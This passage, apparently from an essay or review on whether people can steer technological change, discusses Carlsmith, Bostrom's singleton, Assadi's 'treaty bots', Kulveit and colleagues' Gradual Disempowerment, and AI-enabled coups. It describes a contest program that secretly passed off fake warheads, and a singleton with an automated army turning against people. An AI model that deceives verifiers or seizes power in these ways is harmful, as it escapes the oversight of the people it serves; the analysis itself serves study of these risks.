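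Carlsmith uses Aristotle, who defended slavery, to work out when such control would be a mistake. He asks whether Aristotle, if he heard all our arguments and thought them through, would be glad that he hadn't stopped later generations from abolishing slavery. Asking whether we are glad that Aristotle didn't shape our values wouldn't help, because people with almost any values would be glad to have them. If Aristotle would be glad, then he would have been wrong by his own standards to stop those generations. A cautious generation therefore has a reason to leave its descendants room to disagree with it.

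Control doesn't have to cover everything. The farmers' council limits pumping but lets the farmers choose their crops. Bostrom similarly says that a singleton could let people experiment and step in only when something threatened its basic rules. Such a singleton would be safer than a government that planned everything, provided the singleton could tell which changes were dangerous and would give up its emergency powers after using them.

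Of the three conditions, Assadi is most hopeful about promoting coordination, because it would also reduce the risk of war. But he adds that if competition has shaped history more than anyone's decisions have, a decision to stop competition is less likely to succeed.

### Would AI change the answer?

AI might help people make and keep agreements. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce a deal. These might enforce deals that no court can, as long as neither side could tamper with them. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it is to prevent tampering. Contestants had to write a program that seemed to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly let a country pass off a fake. The winning program did this by changing how much data it analysed. Some people expect advanced AI systems to coordinate easily by reading one another's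 code, but Assadi replies that systems like today's may be as hard to read as brains.

AI might also make competition fiercer. *The Choice Transition* says that a company today can put some of its owners' and workers' values ahead of profit, partly because its rivals can't expand overnight and also have people with consciences. Companies run by AI might not be limited by slow growth or by people's consciences.

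This may seem to matter little if Lee and Murphy are right that people never controlled technology, because AI can't take away control that people never had.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose the influence they still have over economies, governments and cultures, even if no AI system rebelled. It argues that these systems have served people fairly well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and consent. A government that relies on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to, and one that relied on taxes from automated companies might have less still. As AI replaced people in one part of society, people would find it harder to defend their interests in the others.

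Lee and Kulveit et al. could both be right, as the example of a bus company shows. No passenger sets the timetable, but a company that depends on fares has to run buses where people want to go. If the city starts paying it a fixed sum regardless of how many people ride, the passengers lose their influence, although they never controlled the company.

That would be a new kind of loss. Farming and factories spread without anyone choosing the result, but landowners still needed farmhands and mill owners still needed weavers, who could strike or leave. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, the staff's threat to resign helped bring him back. *Liberty by Design* makes the same point about armies. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, but a commander whose forces were fully automated wouldn't need their cooperation.

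However, being needed has often given people little protection. Early states needed farmers and may have built walls to keep them in, and slaveholders needed slaves. People gain influence from their work only if they can refuse to do it, which is why laws and votes matter too. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that dependence on human labour was ever enough by itself to protect people.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends guarding against AI-enabled coups by spreading power widely and keeping checks and balances. This may conflict with Bostrom's remedy, a singleton. A singleton with an automated army and workforce could prevent harmful competition, but it would be very hard to remove if it turned against the people it was meant to protect.
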